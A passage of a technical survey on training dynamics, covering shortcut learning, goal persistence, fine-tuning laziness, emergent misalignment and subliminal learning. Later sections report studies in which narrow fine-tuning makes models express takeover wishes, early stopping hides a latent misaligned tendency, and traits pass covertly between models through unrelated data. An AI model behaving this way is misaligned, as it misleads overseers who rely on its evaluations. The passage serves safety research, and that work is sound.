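That the encoding decides does not mean that the threshold is the same for every network. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, use a known formula for the tangent kernel of an infinitely wide ReLU network with one hidden layer:

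$$K(x,x')=\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert x'\rVert\,\kappa(u),\qquad \kappa(u)=\frac1\pi\left(2u(\pi-\arccos u)+\sqrt{1-u^2}\right),$$

where $u$ is the cosine of the angle between the two inputs. In the coin task without counterexamples there is only one training input, so a lazy network's score for a coin on the left has the sign of $\kappa(u)$ with $u=(1-c^2)/(1+c^2)$. This changes sign at $u\approx-0.39$, or $c\approx1.52$. At $c=1.1$, a linear policy would go to the coin and a lazy ReLU network would run away from it.

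A rough calculation for the rich regime suggests why the behavior of finite-width networks is hard to predict. Training turns the useful ReLU units towards $(1,c)$. When the coin is on the left, such a unit outputs a multiple of $\max(0,\,1-c^2)$. If $c$ is below 1, this is positive and the agent goes right. If $c$ is above 1, it is zero, and the decision depends on units that were inactive on the training input and still have their random initial weights. With only a few hidden units, the agent could then go left or right.

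### A switch that comes late

In the coin task with counterexamples, the network learns the intended behaviour long after it learns the proxy. Weight decay can cause a similar delay in networks that start in the lazy regime, and the feature they learn later can be better or worse than the one they learn first.

*Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* (Lyu, Jin and colleagues, 2023) studies networks with large initial weights and a small weight decay $\lambda$. Like the ReLU networks without biases described earlier, these networks are homogeneous, meaning that multiplying all weights by $k$ multiplies the output by $k^L$, where $L$ is the number of layers. The paper's proof also requires a smooth activation. The weights start at $\alpha\bar\theta$, where $\alpha$ is large and $\bar\theta$ is a fixed vector for which the initial output is zero.

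At first, training fits the data with a tiny change in the direction of the weights, while weight decay shrinks their length:

$$\theta(t)\approx\alpha e^{-\lambda t}\,\bar\theta.$$

By homogeneity, the network then behaves like one that starts at $\bar\theta$ with an output scale of $(\alpha e^{-\lambda t})^L$. As long as this scale is large, the network stays lazy. It ceases to be large when $\alpha e^{-\lambda t}\approx1$, which gives the switch time

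$$t_{\text{switch}}\approx\frac{\ln\alpha}{\lambda}.$$

Lyu and colleagues proved that for classification, shortly before this time, the network makes the same predictions as a kernel classifier built on the initial tangent kernel. Shortly after it, the weights satisfy the first-order conditions for maximizing the margin among weights of a given length. The margin is the smallest score in favour of the correct answer on any training example, and these conditions are necessary but not sufficient for maximizing it. "Shortly" means within any fixed fraction of the switch time, once $\alpha$ is large enough, so the transition looks sudden on a logarithmic time axis but can still take many steps.

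The switch happens after $\ln\alpha/(\eta\lambda)$ steps, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Lyu and colleagues trained a two-layer ReLU network on modular addition with $\eta=0.002$ and $\lambda=0.0001$, so $1/(\eta\lambda)$ is 5 million steps. By the formula, making the initial weights 100 times larger should add about 23 million steps. In their experiments, larger initial weights and smaller weight decay both delayed generalization. Without weight decay, the network still generalized, but gradually.

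In an example from Lyu and colleagues, a network is trained on some entries of the multiplication table for 1, 2 and 3, and its predictions for the missing entries change at the switch. In the early phase, it fits the entries it was given and predicts zero for the missing ones. In the late phase, it moves toward a matrix with few independent rows, and these predictions become the correct products. In a larger test, with 97 rows and 5 percent of the entries visible, the network fitted the training data in about 10 steps, but the test loss fell only after about a million.

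The same switch can also destroy good generalization. In a diagonal network, the early solution spreads its weight over many inputs and the late one concentrates it on a few, as in the two solutions Woodworth and colleagues described. Lyu and colleagues built one dataset where switching to the late solution improves generalization and another where it harms it.

In the first task, 3 of 100,000 inputs determined the label, and the network was trained on 256 examples. Ignoring constants, the bounds imply that the spread-out solution needs about 300,000 examples and the concentrated one about 100. The network fitted the training data quickly but did badly on new data at first. It later reached 100 percent test accuracy.

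In the second dataset, a wide gap separated the two classes along a direction that mixed many inputs. After 32 examples, the early solution had 100 percent test accuracy. With much longer training, accuracy fell almost to chance, 50 percent. Lyu and colleagues call this drop "misgrokking".

Training accuracy stayed perfect throughout, so only a test on held-out data would have revealed the drop. If a safety researcher finds early in training that a model generalizes as intended, that result may not hold after longer training with the same data and weight decay. The switch formula gives a rough idea of how long to keep testing. With $\eta\lambda=0.0001$ and initial weights ten times the size at which training turns rich, the switch would come after about 23,000 steps. Most language models are trained with AdamW, which doesn't satisfy the theorem's assumptions, so for them the formula gives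 an order-of-magnitude estimate at best.

### Shortcuts in lazy and rich networks

Researchers who study image classifiers usually call a misgeneralizing feature a spurious feature or a shortcut. A standard example is Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs in which most waterbirds appear against water and most land birds against land. A classifier can do well in training by using the background.

Morwani and colleagues proved that a network trained in the rich regime can rely on one simple feature and ignore all others. In their data, the input coordinates are independent given the label. One coordinate separates the classes with a single threshold, while the others require a nonlinear boundary. Their network has one infinitely wide hidden layer of ReLU units and is trained with cross-entropy loss. If training converges and some technical conditions hold, the network uses only the simple coordinate,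 no matter how many of the others could also separate the classes.

To test this on real images, they trained a hidden layer of 100 units on top of a frozen image network with 2,048 output features, then looked for a few directions in those features that determined the prediction. On Waterbirds, a rich network was 91.9 percent accurate. It was still 91.5 percent accurate when they kept only its three most important directions from each image and took everything else from another image. A second network trained without these directions also did well, so the first had ignored usable information.

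Lazy networks behaved similarly, however. On Waterbirds, the lazy network reached 89.7 percent accuracy using only six directions, compared with 90.5 percent when intact. The difference between rich and lazy networks was clearer on a ten-class image set. The rich network's accuracy fell from 79.5 to 75.9 percent when it was restricted to 10 directions, while the lazy network's fell from 80.0 to 68.3 percent with 15. For a much more specialized dataset, Morwani and colleagues proved that a lazy network's predictions depend only on the simple coordinate. So laziness doesn't prevent reliance on a few directions. These experiments don't show which directions are wrong, since three directions could encode the bird as easily as the background.

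George, Lajoie and Baratin (2022), in *Lazy vs hasty*, measured reliance on the shortcut directly and varied only the output scale. They trained copies of the same initial network at scales of 0.5, 1 and 100 on Waterbirds and on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits. The CelebA task was to recognize blond hair, and gender was a shortcut because 24 percent of the women were blond but only 2 percent of the men. They compared the networks at equal accuracy on the examples that fit the shortcut, because the rich networks learn faster overall.

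Early in training, the lazy network did better on examples that broke the pattern, so it had higher accuracy on a balanced test set. Later the three networks reached similar accuracy, though the rich ones were slightly ahead on Waterbirds. Results on the coin task with counterexamples are similar. When the networks have made equal progress, the rich one relies more on the proxy, but this difference may not last.

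The preference for easy examples can also help when some labels are wrong. When George and colleagues randomly mislabelled 15 percent of the training images in another dataset, the rich network spent longer than the lazy one learning the correct labels while almost ignoring the wrong ones. Its lowest test loss was also lower than the lazy network's. But the training process has no information about whether a rare exception is a labelling mistake or the only evidence against a shortcut.

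Their solvable model shows that richness can also change the order of learning. How fast a network learns a pattern depends on the square of the input's length in the lazy regime, and on the input's length multiplied by the target's size in the rich regime. Suppose one example has an input of length 2 and a target of 0.5, another has an input of length 1 and a target of 4, and the two inputs are at right angles. A lazy network learns the first example four times as fast as the second, while a rich network learns the second four times as fast as the first. A lazy control run therefore doesn't reliably predict which feature a rich network will learn first.

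### How a shortcut delays the intended feature

In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) studied how the difficulty of a shortcut affects how a network learns the feature it competes with. They built tasks from strings of $+1$s and $-1$s in which the intended feature always predicts the label and the shortcut agrees with the label in a fraction $p$ of the examples. In one family of tasks, each feature is a parity, which is the product of several entries. Gradient descent takes longer to learn a parity of more entries, so they could control each feature's difficulty precisely by choosing the number of entries.

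Simpler shortcuts and stronger correlations generally delayed the intended feature more. Even a shortcut nearly as hard as the intended feature still caused a substantial delay. The correlation had little effect up to a threshold, and then its effect grew abruptly. But the two-layer networks, which received fresh data at every step, eventually learned the intended feature perfectly even at $p=0.99$.

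Part of the delay follows from a short calculation. Suppose the network has learned the shortcut and assigns its answer the correct probability, $p$. The remaining error is $1-p$ on the examples that fit the shortcut and $p$ on the exceptions, so the average is $2p(1-p)$. Before training it was $1/2$. The gradient that builds the intended feature has therefore shrunk by a factor of

$$4p(1-p).$$

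At $p=0.95$ the factor is 0.19, as in the coin task. At $p=0.99$ it is 0.04, so the intended feature grows 25 times more slowly.

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, June 2026) gives a proof that covers the competition between features over a whole training run, for a two-layer ReLU network trained on random batches with logistic loss. Each input has $d$ entries of $+1$ or $-1$. The label depends on whether the first two entries differ, a rule called exclusive-or (XOR). The third entry agrees with the label except in a small fraction $m$ of the examples.

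When the initial weights are small, each hidden unit's output weight first takes the same sign as the unit's weight on the shortcut. The shortcut then grows exponentially. The bounds for the XOR feature also grow exponentially, but with a constant boost that is smaller by a factor of about $\sqrt d$, or 100 for 10,000 entries. Eventually the shortcut is strong enough to suppress the gradient for the XOR feature. As $d$ grows, accuracy approaches 100 percent on examples that fit the shortcut and zero on the exceptions. The network could learn XOR from the same amount of data if the shortcut were absent.

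The theorem requires the exceptions to become rarer as $d$ grows, with $m$ much smaller than $1/\ln d$. For a constant share of exceptions, LaBonte and Muthukumar offer simulations and a simplified model of one hidden unit. In that model, the shortcut levels off at a strength of $\sqrt{\gamma}$ with $\gamma=\ln((1-m)/m)$, and the XOR feature overtakes it after a time

$$\tau=\frac{\ln(\sqrt{\gamma}/w_0)}{2m(1-m)\gamma},$$

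where $w_0$ is the XOR feature's strength when the shortcut levels off. For $w_0=0.01$, this gives 13 when a tenth of the examples are exceptions, 59 when a hundredth are and about 400 when a thousandth are. Training for ten times as long would thus more than make up for having ten times fewer exceptions, although without exceptions the XOR feature would never catch up.

Learning the intended feature does not remove the shortcut. Both groups found that some hidden units specialize in the shortcut and others in the intended feature, and that the shortcut units persist when the correlation is strong. Qiu, Kuang and Goel found that retraining only the output layer on balanced data improved performance on exceptions to the correlation, mainly by reducing the weight on the shortcut units. If a probe finds the intended feature in a badly behaved network, retraining the output layer may therefore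 correct most of the bad behaviour, but it leaves the shortcut in the hidden layer, where later training could use it again.

A network can learn the shortcut and the intended feature at the same time. Some popular methods for removing shortcuts depend on the shortcut being learned first, since they stop training a first model early and treat its mistakes as the likely exceptions to the shortcut. Qiu, Kuang and Goel found that the network learned both features together in tasks where each feature builds up gradually from simpler parts. The methods then identified the exceptions poorly, and giving more weight to the examples they selected did not improve accuracy on the exceptions.

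### Goals that persist from an earlier stage

The training discussed so far uses one fixed set of examples or one fixed distribution. When training has several stages, features from an earlier stage are already present when the next one begins. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (May 2026), Brown and Young measured how this affects an agent's goals.

Brown and Young trained agents in small mazes to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Some agents trained for one stage of 3 million steps, and others had a second stage with a different object. They then placed two objects in each maze and counted how often the agent reached each one first. The main analysis covered 108 agents and 276 pairs of objects, almost none of which the agents had seen together.

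The agents' preferences were fairly consistent. A single score per object predicted the more frequent choice in 89.7 percent of the pairs that Brown and Young had held out, although training did not require the agents to rank unfamiliar objects. Shape generally influenced the choice more than colour. The value an agent placed on a colour or shape in the first stage persisted through the second, even if the second goal lacked it. When the two goals shared a property, the agent came to value that property more, and the second goal's new property gained less value than it would have otherwise.

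Brown and Young predict these effects by modelling the agent's values as a few hidden quantities that change during training in whatever direction would raise the reward. They show that the changes resemble repeated projection, in which each stage moves the values only as far as the new goal requires. In a simplified version that reproduces the main findings, an object's value is the sum of the values of its colour and shape, and each stage raises the goal object's value to 1 with the smallest possible change.

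| Training | Red | Cross | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red ring only | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Red cross, then red ring | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Red ring, then red cross | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

In the second row, the red ring already has a value of 0.5 when the second stage begins, because it is red. Training adds only another 0.5, split equally between the colour and the new shape. This agent would choose a blue cross over a blue ring, although its most recent training rewarded it only for reaching a ring. The shared colour leaves less error to correct, which limits the growth of the new shape much as a shortcut limits the growth of the intended feature.

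The simplified model has fixed features, so persistence doesn't require rich training. Brown and Young varied the goals, their order and the presence of distracting objects, so their experiments give little evidence about how richness changes the result. Their agents are also small convolutional networks, very different from the language models in which emergent misalignment raises a related question about how later training affects existing features. If an agent in a small experiment with several training stages pursues the wrong goal after the second stage, researchers can still check whether the goal came from the first stage by training a control agent only on the second.

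### Whether richness makes misgeneralization worse

George and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that richness makes misgeneralization worse, because they changed the output scale and kept the initial network and the data the same. The effect was clear early in training but had largely disappeared by the end. The XOR proof is weaker evidence because it includes no lazy network for comparison. A lazy network may not learn XOR efficiently either, so making the network lazier wouldn't necessarily produce the intended behaviour.

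*Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) reports that large learning rates reduced reliance on spurious features across several datasets, architectures and optimizers. This seems to contradict the early results of George and colleagues, because a larger learning rate can make training richer. But a larger learning rate also takes the network further in the same number of steps, possibly past the stage at which the shortcut dominates. Comparing runs at the same training loss, for several values of that loss, would help separate the two effects.

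Most of these results fit the claim that richness makes a network rely more strongly on whichever feature has the largest pull, and that the training data determine whether this reliance can be reversed. If no training example separates the proxy from the goal, neither richness nor longer training reliably favours the goal. A lazier network may be less extreme, but at $c=0.9$ it still runs the wrong way. If some examples do separate the two, a rich network can be more wrong at first and still end up right, so the length of training matters at least as much as the output scale.

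This makes the share of counterexamples the most useful setting to change. In the coin task, placing the coin at random in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the episodes lowers the proxy's initial pull to $1-\varepsilon$ and leaves the goal's at $c$. The goal grows first only if $\varepsilon$ exceeds $1-c$, or 10 percent of the episodes at $c=0.9$ and half of them at $c=0.5$. Smaller shares can still correct the behaviour later. Langosco and colleagues needed only 2 percent, but at the corresponding $p=0.99$ the goal grows so slowly that a shorter run might have failed.

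In a real network, nobody can read the pulls directly from the encoding. Qiu, Kuang and Goel measure a feature's difficulty by how long gradient descent takes to learn it, and experimenters can use the same idea to make a workable forecast. Before the main experiment, they can train two small control networks with the same initialization and learning rate, one on data where only the intended feature predicts the answer and one where only the suspected proxy does. If the proxy appears earlier in its control than the intended feature does in the other, it should also appear first in the main run. Dividing the gap between the two onset times by $4p(1-p)$ gives a rough estimate of how long after the proxy the intended feature will appear. For example, if the proxy appears at step 1,000, the intended feature appears at step 3,000, and $p=0.95$, the intended feature should appear at around step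 11,500 in the main run, so a network trained for only 5,000 steps would have learned only the proxy.

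## Fine-tuning a network that already has features

Most safety experiments on language models start from a pretrained network, whose weights replace the random initialization. The pretrained network may already have features that a new network would have to learn from small random weights. Its weights also set the initial tangent kernel, which determines what the model can learn without building new features. This kernel already reflects grammar, facts and the difference between good and bad advice, so even lazy fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour in complicated ways.

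### Why fine-tuning can be nearly lazy

A single fine-tuning run can be lazy for features the model already has and rich for features it still has to learn. Suppose pretraining has left both weights of the two-weight network at 1, and fine-tuning raises the target for their product from 1 to 1.1. Each weight then grows by 4.9 percent, the tangent kernel grows by 10 percent, and half of the change is complete at $t=0.34$. Now suppose the new task also needs a second feature of strength 0.1, which pretraining left at 0.0001. The kernel for that feature has to grow a thousandfold, and by the onset formula the feature reaches half its target strength at $t=34.5$, which is about a hundred times as long.

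Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, looked for lazy behaviour in RoBERTa-base, a model of roughly 100 million parameters that fills in masked words. They fine-tuned it on 14 classification tasks with 16 or 64 examples per class. They counted a run as lazy if it passed three tests:

- A classifier built on the initial kernel reached at least 90 percent of the fine-tuned model's performance.
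- The linearized model made at least half of the improvement that fine-tuning made.
- The average relative change in the kernel's entries was below 2.

Eight of the 14 tasks passed consistently. The thresholds were chosen by hand, and the last is loose enough that a kernel whose entries had all doubled would pass.

How closely the kernel classifier matched fine-tuning depended on the prompt. For film reviews, the researchers added words such as "It was" and let the model fill in "great" or "terrible", which turns classification into the task the model was pretrained on. With 16 examples per class, the kernel classifier reached 88.3 percent accuracy on one set of reviews, compared with 89.0 percent for fine-tuning. For sorting questions by type, the prompt was only a colon, and the kernel classifier reached 56.0 percent, compared with 80.3 percent for fine-tuning. Malladi and colleagues proved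 that fine-tuning becomes lazy in the infinite-width limit if the pretrained model's initial error on the prompted task goes to zero. This agrees with the laziness measure $\kappa$ of Chizat and colleagues, which is proportional to the distance between the initial output and the target.

Evidence from larger models is more about the kernel's direction than its size. In *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tracked the kernel of two 8-billion-parameter models while training them to classify the sentiment of financial text. The kernel changed, but its cosine similarity to the initial kernel stayed above 0.99. They proved that training then follows the initial kernel at a varying speed, plus an error term. At a cosine of 0.99, their bound still allows an error of up to 14 percent of the largest step the initial kernel could produce.

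The cosine between the kernels before and after training can also stay high when the network learns a new feature, because the strongest features dominate the cosine. In the example with two features, it is 0.996 even though the second feature's part of the kernel grew a thousandfold.

Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, study the effect of individual training steps. For a model that gives probabilities $\pi$ to the possible next tokens, a step on example $(x,y)$ changes the log-probabilities on another input $x'$ by

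$$\Delta\log\pi(\cdot\mid x')\approx-\eta\,A(x')\,K(x',x)\,G(x,y).$$

$G$ is the error signal on the training example, $K$ is the tangent kernel, and $A$ accounts for the constraint that probabilities sum to one. This approximation holds for any small step, in both lazy and rich training. Predicting a whole run from the initial kernel requires the further assumption that the kernel stays constant. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) reports that Ren and Sutherland tested a weaker assumption, that the relative influence of one example on others stays roughly stable, and found that it held in language-model fine-tuning.

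Ren and Sutherland used this framework to suggest why a fine-tuned model may answer one question with phrases or facts it learned for another. They also explained why training for too long on pairs of preferred and rejected answers can make even the preferred answers less likely. Unexpected behaviour late in fine-tuning is therefore not, on its own, evidence that the model has learned a new feature.

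There is good evidence that fine-tuning is nearly lazy on short classification tasks with a suitable prompt. Most safety experiments involve long, open-ended answers, and applying the claim to them is largely extrapolation.

### Learning rate, steps and adapters

A higher learning rate can move a task out of the lazy regime. Malladi and colleagues found that the kernel classifier could sort news articles by topic, which suggests that fine-tuning with a very small learning rate would have worked too. But Adam gave the best accuracy at a larger learning rate, where training was no longer lazy.

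The number of steps matters because fine-tuning usually has nothing that holds the weights near their pretrained values. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, add a penalty of strength $\lambda$ on the distance from the pretrained weights $\theta_0$. For squared error, they prove that

$$\lVert\theta_t-\theta_0\rVert\le C\,\frac{1-e^{-\lambda t}}{\lambda},$$

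where $C$ depends on the initial error and on how sensitive the outputs are to the weights. Without the penalty, the bound becomes $Ct$ and grows for as long as training continues. At $t=100$ it is $100C$ without the penalty and about $10C$ with $\lambda=0.1$. These are upper limits, and real weights may move much less. Their bound on the gap between the network and its linearized copy keeps growing with time even when the penalty is on. Ordinary weight decay is no substitute for this penalty, since it pulls weights towards zero.

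Most fine-tuning experiments train low-rank adapters (LoRA) instead of all the weights. An adapter freezes each pretrained matrix $W$ and replaces it with

$$W+s\,BA,$$

where $B$ and $A$ are thin trainable matrices and $s$ is a fixed multiplier. One of the two starts random and the other at zero, so the model is unchanged at the start. Malladi and colleagues proved that with SGD and a high enough rank (the number of columns in $B$), an adapter without a multiplier has nearly the same kernel as full fine-tuning. If full fine-tuning is lazy, adapter training is lazy as well.

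The multiplier $s$ acts like an output scale for the adapter. Suppose a single entry starts with $b=1$ and $a=0$, and $s\,ab$ has to reach 1. The conservation law for two weights implies that $b$ grows by 0.1 percent when $s=20$, by 10 percent when $s=2$, and to more than three times its initial value when $s=0.1$. A large multiplier therefore keeps the adapter lazy, but it does not make the whole model lazier, because the effective weight $W+s\,BA$ moves equally far in all three cases.

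A larger multiplier also speeds up training if the learning rate stays the same. Doubling $s$ quadruples the first change in the effective weights under SGD and doubles it under Adam. Common software sets $s$ to a constant, alpha, divided by the rank. With alpha at 64, raising the rank from 32 to 256 lowers $s$ from 2 to 0.25. If the random matrix has entries of the same size at both ranks, the first step along the gradient becomes eight times smaller under SGD and stays about the same under Adam. This calculation covers only the start of training, but it shows that two experiments with the same learning rate and different adapter settings can differ in richness.

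### Reusing old features and learning new ones

How rich fine-tuning is can also depend on how the network was initialized before pretraining. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, 2026) solved this problem for diagonal linear networks, which give each input its own hidden weight $w$ and output weight $v$. The setup uses two copies with opposite signs, so that the network's output starts at zero. After pretraining, the copies are balanced to bring the output back to zero and all output weights are reset to a common value, so only the hidden weights keep what the network learned in pretraining.

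Three parameters describe the initialization. The absolute scale is $c=w^2+v^2$ at the start of pretraining. The relative scale is $\lambda=(w^2-v^2)/c$, which runs from −1, where the output weights are much larger than the hidden weights, to 1, where the hidden weights are much larger. The third, $\gamma$, is the value of the reset output weights.

Many sets of coefficients $\beta$ may fit the fine-tuning data. Anguita and colleagues proved that gradient flow chooses the set with the lowest total penalty, where the penalty for each coefficient is

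$$q(\beta)=\frac m4\left(1-\sqrt{1+\frac{4\beta^2}{m^2}}+\frac{2\beta}{m}\,\text{arcsinh}\frac{2\beta}{m}\right).$$

The number $m$ is the tangent kernel for that coefficient at the start of fine-tuning. For $\gamma=0$,

$$m=2c(1+\lambda)\left(1+\sqrt{1+(\beta_{\text{pre}}/c)^2}\right),$$

where $\beta_{\text{pre}}$ is the coefficient that pretraining learned. A nonzero $\gamma$ adds the same amount, proportional to $\gamma^2$, to every $m$.

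The penalty is about $\beta^2/2m$ when $\beta$ is much smaller than $m$, which gives the spread-out solution of lazy training. Once $\beta$ is much larger than $m$, the penalty becomes almost proportional to $\beta$, which gives the sparse solution of rich training. A large $\beta_{\text{pre}}$ raises $m$, so the network can reuse the old feature with little penalty.

The table applies these formulas to a coefficient of size 1 and an old feature of strength 1, with $\gamma=0$. The exponent measures how the penalty for an old feature grows with its coefficient. It is 2 in the lazy regime and 1 in the rich regime. The dependence measures how that penalty changes with pretrained strength. At −1, doubling the pretrained strength halves the penalty, and at 0 it has no effect.

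| Fine-tuning regime | $c$ | $\lambda$ | Exponent | Dependence | Penalty of a new feature relative to an old one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lazy, reuses old features | 0.001 | 0.99 | 1.96 | −0.96 | 21 |
| Rich, partly reuses old features | 0.001 | −0.9 | 1.43 | −0.43 | 3.9 |
| Rich, nearly independent of pretraining | 0.001 | −0.9999 | 1.11 | −0.11 | 1.7 |
| Lazy, independent of pretraining | 100 | 0 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 1.0 |

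Anguita and colleagues proved that the sum of the exponent and the dependence is always between 1 and 2. So no network can have an exponent of 1 and a dependence of −1, a combination that would reuse old features fully and still favour a sparse solution.

The relative scale moves a network along this trade-off because it determines which layer holds what pretraining learned. If the output weights start much larger, the hidden weights stay small throughout pretraining. Resetting the output weights then leaves a network with small weights, so fine-tuning is rich. If the hidden weights start larger, they still hold large features after the reset, so fine-tuning is lazy.

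Lazy reuse gives the lowest error when the new task uses exactly the pretrained features. The intermediate regime is best when the task needs only some of those features, and the nearly independent rich regime is best when it needs entirely different ones.

To test the theory in a nonlinear network, Anguita and colleagues pretrained ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on 98 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100 and fine-tuned it on the other two. They repeated this with 50 random choices of classes. Shrinking the initial weights of all but the last stage of the network improved accuracy after fine-tuning, while enlarging all the initial weights reduced it. Starting fine-tuning with smaller final-layer weights helped when the number of examples was intermediate. Small initial weights in the early layers also helped with Adam, with a 60/40 split of the classes, and with fine-tuning on house numbers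 from another dataset, SVHN. The ranking of individual settings was not always consistent, though the differences between them were not statistically significant.

Fine-tuning also reduced the number of directions in which the last layer's activations varied, and most of the remaining directions came from pretraining. The theory predicts both results for the intermediate regime. Similarly, in a one-layer transformer trained on modular arithmetic, a smaller initial embedding generally improved fine-tuning. Moduli that shared no prime factors with those in pretraining were harder to learn.

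In the diagonal network, the relative scale doesn't affect the solution that pretraining finds, so two pretrained models can behave identically and still respond differently to the same fine-tuning data. Someone who downloads a language model can't change how its developers initialized it. A safety result from one model family may therefore not hold in another, for reasons that no test before fine-tuning would reveal. The calculation proves that identical models can respond differently only for the diagonal network, so applying it to language models is an inference.

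### Emergent misalignment and when it appears

In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning on a narrow task makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when they trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code and the model began to express wishes such as taking over the world. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner et al., 2025) then reported it in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters and described a sudden transition during training.

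Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, seem to contradict the finding about small models. They fine-tuned 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters on 5,400 examples of insecure code, using rank-32 adapters and about 40 training steps. Each model then completed 240 neutral sentence openings three times, and another language model scored the completions from 0 to 10 for alignment. They measured misalignment by comparing each model's scores with those of a copy trained on secure code. Only two models, with 235 and 671 billion parameters, were significantly misaligned with both random seeds, and three more were misaligned with one seed. Across these models and GPT-4o, the correlation between size and misalignment was 0.67.

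Differences in training data explain most of the apparent conflict. Turner and colleagues used harmful advice about medicine, finance and extreme sports instead of code. When Schreiber and Goldstein switched to reckless medical advice, all 12 models became misaligned, including the one with 4 billion parameters.

| Schreiber and Goldstein's results | Insecure code | Reckless medical advice |
|---|---|---|
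| Misaligned models | 2 of 12 (both seeds) | 12 of 12 |
| Average progress in training at the last checkpoint without misalignment | 93% of the coding skill | 39% of the fall in loss |
| Correlation with model size | 0.67 | 0.90 |

Fine-tuning on harmful advice also had strong effects in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026). Models trained on such advice about medicine, finance and sports gave misaligned answers to questions outside those subjects 27, 35 and 27 percent of the time, respectively.

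The measures of misalignment also differ. A percentage of misaligned answers counts every bad answer, while a difference from a control model excludes damage that any fine-tuning would cause. Schreiber and Goldstein's test also includes questions about harm and safety, which are much closer to medical advice than to code. Some of the misalignment after medical training may therefore extend fairly directly from what the model learned.

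The two papers therefore do not conflict about whether small models can become misaligned. The effect of size is less certain. Schreiber and Goldstein warn that the two largest effects, in DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o, could account for the correlation with code, and GPT-4o's size is an outside estimate. They also chose each model's learning rate with a scaling heuristic and trained every model for 40 steps. If misalignment starts later in small models under this recipe, 40 steps may have been too few to see it.

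By step 8, the largest model trained on insecure code had learned 93 percent of the coding skill with one seed and all of it with the other. Misalignment became statistically significant only later. This resembles the example at the start of this section, where the existing feature adapts quickly and the dormant one appears much later. The resemblance is weaker evidence than it seems, because Schreiber and Goldstein called a checkpoint safe if its difference from the control was not statistically significant. An effect that grew slowly from the first step would therefore also seem to begin late.

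Steady change inside a model can also produce a sudden change in its answers. Suppose the log-odds of a misaligned answer start at −6 and rise by 0.2 per step.

| Step | Log-odds | Probability of a misaligned answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | 0.2% |
| 15 | −3 | 5% |
| 30 | 0 | 50% |
| 40 | 2 | 88% |

A lazy model could produce this curve. Log-probabilities help separate the two explanations because they reveal a change before it shows in sampled answers. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* uses them to measure the shift in a model's preference between fixed aligned and misaligned answers. If this shift were recorded at every checkpoint, a straight line from the first step would suggest lazy learning, while slow exponential growth followed by a rapid rise would suggest a new feature.

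Schreiber and Goldstein's follow-up suggests that a model can have a tendency to misbehave before it shows the behaviour. They stopped training at a safe checkpoint and then used system prompts that encouraged bad behaviour. The model with 235 billion parameters gave misaligned answers 43 to 48 percent of the time at that checkpoint, compared with 52 to 53 percent after full training and 21 to 27 percent in the control. In the largest model, a prompt asking it to be evil produced 45 percent misaligned answers at the safe checkpoint, compared with 74 percent after full training and 36 percent in the control. Stopping early seems to have mostly hidden the tendency in the 235-billion-parameter model and mostly prevented it in the largest model.

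Retraining GPT-4o at 0.03 times the default learning rate removed 76.5 percent of the misalignment and kept 97.7 percent of the performance on the coding task. The reduction in misalignment could come from smaller steps or from less training overall, because the same number of steps at this rate covers only 3 percent of the usual training in gradient-flow time. Running the lower rate for about 33 times as many steps would separate the two explanations. If the misalignment returned, the amount of training would be the cause, and if it did not, the size of each step would matter too.

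Schreiber and Goldstein show that misalignment depends on the number of training steps and the learning rate. They measured behaviour and not the tangent kernel, so it is an inference that the misalignment is the onset of a new feature in rich training. Training a linearized copy of the pretrained model on the same data would test this directly.

### Why subliminal learning needs a shared initialization

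Subliminal learning is the transfer of a trait from one model to another through data that seem unrelated to the trait. In experiments by Cloud and colleagues (2025), a "teacher" model with some trait produces data, such as lists of numbers, and a "student" model trained on those data acquires the trait. The effect depends on teacher and student starting from the same weights, which for language models means the same pretrained model.

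Their explanation follows from a single gradient step. Let both models start at $\theta_0$, and let the teacher take a small step $\delta=-\eta_T\nabla L$ that lowers the loss $L$ for the trait. The student then learns to match the teacher's output on some unrelated input. If $J$ is the derivative of that output with respect to the weights, the two models' outputs differ by about $J\delta$. With squared error, the student's first step is

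$$\Delta\theta=\eta\,J^\top J\,\delta,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \delta\cdot\Delta\theta=\eta\,\lVert J\delta\rVert^2\ge0.$$

The student therefore never moves away from the teacher. Since $\delta$ points along the negative gradient of $L$, the same step changes the student's trait loss by about $-(\eta/\eta_T)\lVert J\delta\rVert^2$, which is never positive. This argument doesn't depend on what the input means.

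For example, let the teacher and student be linear models with two weights, both starting at $(0,0)$, and let the teacher move to $(0.3,0)$. On the input $(1,2)$ the teacher's output is 0.3, and at a learning rate of 0.1 the student moves to $(0.03,0.06)$. This brings its first weight closer to the teacher's but also changes its second weight, which should have stayed at 0. A step on the input $(1,-2)$ then takes the student to $(0.069,-0.018)$, which removes most of the unwanted change. Training on varied inputs therefore transfers the teacher's change more accurately.

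If the student starts from different weights from the teacher, most of the difference between their outputs comes from the different starting points. The student's $J$ also differs from the teacher's, so the correction changes weights that may have nothing to do with the trait. The formula no longer contains a square, so the student is no longer guaranteed to move in the right direction.

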